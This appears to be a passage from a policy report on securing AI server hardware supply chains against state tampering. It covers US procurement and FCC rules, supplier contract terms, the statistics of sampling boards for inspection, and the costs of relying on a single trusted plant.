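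Under the proposed rule, suppliers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify the result. They could do this by identifying their chip sources and consulting a government list, so a certificate wouldn't prove that anyone had opened the machine. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, by the law firm Wiley, cites an official estimate that the rule would cost government and industry more than $1 billion. Private labs could still benefit, because a manufacturer that traces the chips in its drives and power supplies for the government can share the same records with other customers.

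A 2018 law lets the heads of Homeland Security, Defense and national intelligence issue exclusion orders, which ban a particular product or supplier from government systems. An order against a rack maker would bind agencies and contractors, but other customers could keep buying from that company.

The Commerce Department has broader power. Its technology-transaction rules let it block private deals involving technology from foreign adversaries, and it has used them to restrict Chinese technology in cars. But it shelved a restriction on Chinese data centre equipment after a trade truce with Beijing in October 2025, according to *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj News. Five Republican chairs of House committees or subcommittees have asked the department to investigate and restrict adversaries' equipment for AI data centres, according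 to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Restrictions Sought on More Chinese Goods*.

In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took the lead instead. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's actions raise serious questions about the future of Commerce's office for these rules. Most electronic devices that emit radio-frequency energy need FCC authorisation before a company can import or sell them. The FCC refuses authorisation for equipment on its Covered List of security risks.

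The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended this refusal to new devices that contain "logic-bearing" parts, such as management controllers, from listed companies. The refusal applies only if the FCC would also have rejected the device had the listed company made it. Since the entries for Huawei and ZTE cover telecoms equipment, the rule probably affects a rack's network switches more than its servers. The FCC declined, for now, to ban parts from every company under a foreign adversary's control.

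That rule did not cover Chinese optical transceivers, which send data through fibre-optic cables inside data centres, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026). The next rule may cover them. In August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models and hoped to publish it by the end of the year. The FCC hadn't announced a ban by early September, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

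The FCC's newest listings, for products such as drones, routers and power inverters, depend on where a product is made instead of who makes it. To count as American, a product must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65 percent of its cost, with an exception for off-the-shelf goods, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The FCC has no such listing for servers. If it added one, a rack assembled in Texas could fail the test, because foreign chips account for most of its value.

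Export rules affect the alternatives to Taiwan. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to send advanced computing items to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipments for qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report them. An American lab could probably still get boards from Wiwynn's plant in Johor Bahru, while a European lab might have to wait for a licence.

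### Terms to put in a contract

The law doesn't dictate which plant assembles a private lab's servers, so the lab has to specify one in its contract. Intel's Assured Supply Chain programme for selected PC processors is a partial model. Each chip follows a fixed path through particular Intel sites, and the buyer can use software to check which countries the chip passed through. The programme doesn't cover AI servers, and a list of countries is less useful than a list of plants.

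A contract for AI racks could include these terms:

- The supplier names the plant, and the company that owns it, for board assembly, server assembly and rack integration. It needs the buyer's written consent to change any of them.
- The supplier provides a hardware bill of materials that names plants as well as makers, a history for each serial number and a hash of every firmware version. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a standard format for hardware bills of materials.
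- Staff in China can't see the buyer's orders or test results, and can't approve firmware changes.
- The supplier reports new major shareholders, large loans from state banks and any transfer of the plant to another company in its group.
- The buyer chooses the auditor, who can arrive unannounced and switch machines on.
- Subcontractors accept the same terms, down to the factories that make bare circuit boards.

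The contract should also encourage suppliers to disclose problems. Under the proposed rule for Section 5949, a contractor that discovers banned chips during a contract would have to notify the government within 72 hours, according to DLA Piper (2026). The rule would protect contractors from civil liability if they promptly disclosed the problem and tried to fix it. A lab could offer similar protection, because a supplier that expects a large penalty has a reason to hide a suspicious board.

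A contract can't override Chinese secrecy laws, but the lab can insist on the right to reject any part whose origin the supplier can't or won't explain. Compensation is a poor remedy for tampering because it can't undo the theft of a model.

Labs may also struggle to get these terms. NIST says that organisations in general have trouble getting the records of origin that their own security policies require, and it has published a framework for linking such records across companies. Foxconn's capacity is fully booked, so it has little need to make concessions to a small buyer. A lab that rents its racks has to persuade the cloud provider to negotiate, but a hyperscaler that buys thousands of racks has much more bargaining power.

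### How many boards to inspect

Inspecting a small sample of boards can reveal widespread tampering but will probably miss tampering limited to a few boards. Suppose a lab receives 10,000 boards, enough for about 278 racks, and a state has altered 10 of them. If the lab picks 100 boards at random, each altered board has a 99 percent chance of being left out. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent. The lab therefore has only a 9.6 percent chance of finding one, even if its inspectors never miss an altered board they examine. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to inspect about 2,590 boards.

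Real inspectors will miss some changes. If N is the number of boards delivered, n the number inspected, K the number altered, and d the chance that inspectors recognise an altered board in front of them, then:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − d × n/N)^K

The table applies this formula to the same order.

| Chance of recognising an altered board (d) | Chance of finding one in a sample of 100 | Chance of finding one in a sample of 2,590 | Boards to inspect for a 95 percent chance |
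|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6% | 95% | 2,590 |
| 90% | 8.6% | 93% | 2,880 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 75% | 5,180 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 41% | Not possible; inspecting all 10,000 gives 89% |

If d is below about 26 percent, the lab can't reach a 95 percent chance of detection even by inspecting every board. Better equipment may then help more than a larger sample. Repeating the same test won't help if the test can't detect the change. The sample needed also depends on how many boards were altered. If the state altered only one, a perfect inspection of 100 boards would have a 1 percent chance of finding it, and the lab would have to inspect 9,500 boards to reach 95 percent.

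The lab should spread its sample across many racks. Taking three racks apart would cover 108 boards, but if all ten altered boards were in the same rack, the chance of choosing that rack would be 1.1 percent. Picking 100 boards at random gives a 9.6 percent chance of finding at least one altered board, however the attacker distributed the altered ones.

Manufacturing records can make inspection much more effective by letting the lab focus on boards from a suspect plant. If that plant had made 1,000 of the boards, including all ten altered ones, inspecting 100 of its boards would give about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one altered board. The lab should choose the sample itself after delivery and check the machines' identities electronically, since the Supermicro case showed how easily someone can move a label.

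Sharing inspection results would help buyers detect an attack on the whole market. If ten buyers each received 10,000 boards, 10 of them altered, and each inspected 100 of them without missing any alterations, the chance that at least one buyer would find an altered board would be 63 percent. Sharing would help much less if the state had altered boards for only one lab.

Inspection can also be expensive, because some laboratory methods destroy the board. A rack with 36 Vera Rubin boards costs up to $8.8 million, so each board is worth at most about $244,000. Destroying 100 would cost up to about $24 million, or about 1 percent of the price of the order.

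### Price, delay and dependence on one plant

No good public figure exists for how much more it costs to assemble a rack in Texas than in Mexico. The Mexican share of a rack's value is an estimated 3 to 7 percent. If that share cost twice as much in Texas, the rack's price would rise by the same 3 to 7 percent, which is roughly $70 million to $170 million for 278 Vera Rubin racks at the top price.

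Waiting a few months for boards from a particular plant could cost more than the move to Texas. Those racks would be worth about $2.4 billion, so if they stay useful for four years, each month of delay wastes about $50 million of their value. A frontier lab may lose more than that by falling behind its competitors.

Stricter requirements also leave fewer suppliers. A lab that insists on American boards for its Nvidia racks effectively has one source, Wistron's Fort Worth plant. Chinese companies make two thirds of the world's optical transceivers, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026), so a buyer that refuses Chinese transceivers has to compete for the remaining third.

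Buying from one trusted plant conflicts with the draft SL5 standard's advice to diversify. If the most cautious labs all bought boards from Fort Worth, a foreign intelligence service would know where to concentrate its efforts, and a fire or power failure there could stop supply to all of them.

A lab can reduce this conflict by using different racks for different work. Thiergart and colleagues separate the systems that handle model weights from the rest of a lab's secure network. The lab could reserve racks with Fort Worth boards for the weights and use racks with Taiwanese boards for other research. An altered Taiwanese board would be further from the weights, though it might still expose research secrets. If production in Fort Worth stopped, the lab would still have a second supplier but would need to decide whether to trust its boards with the weights.

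Asking for plant names and serial number records costs far less than any of these measures, and they make later inspections more effective. Paying extra for assembly in Texas makes the most sense for racks that will hold a frontier model's weights, and only if the lab has also checked who owns the plant and where the boards come from.
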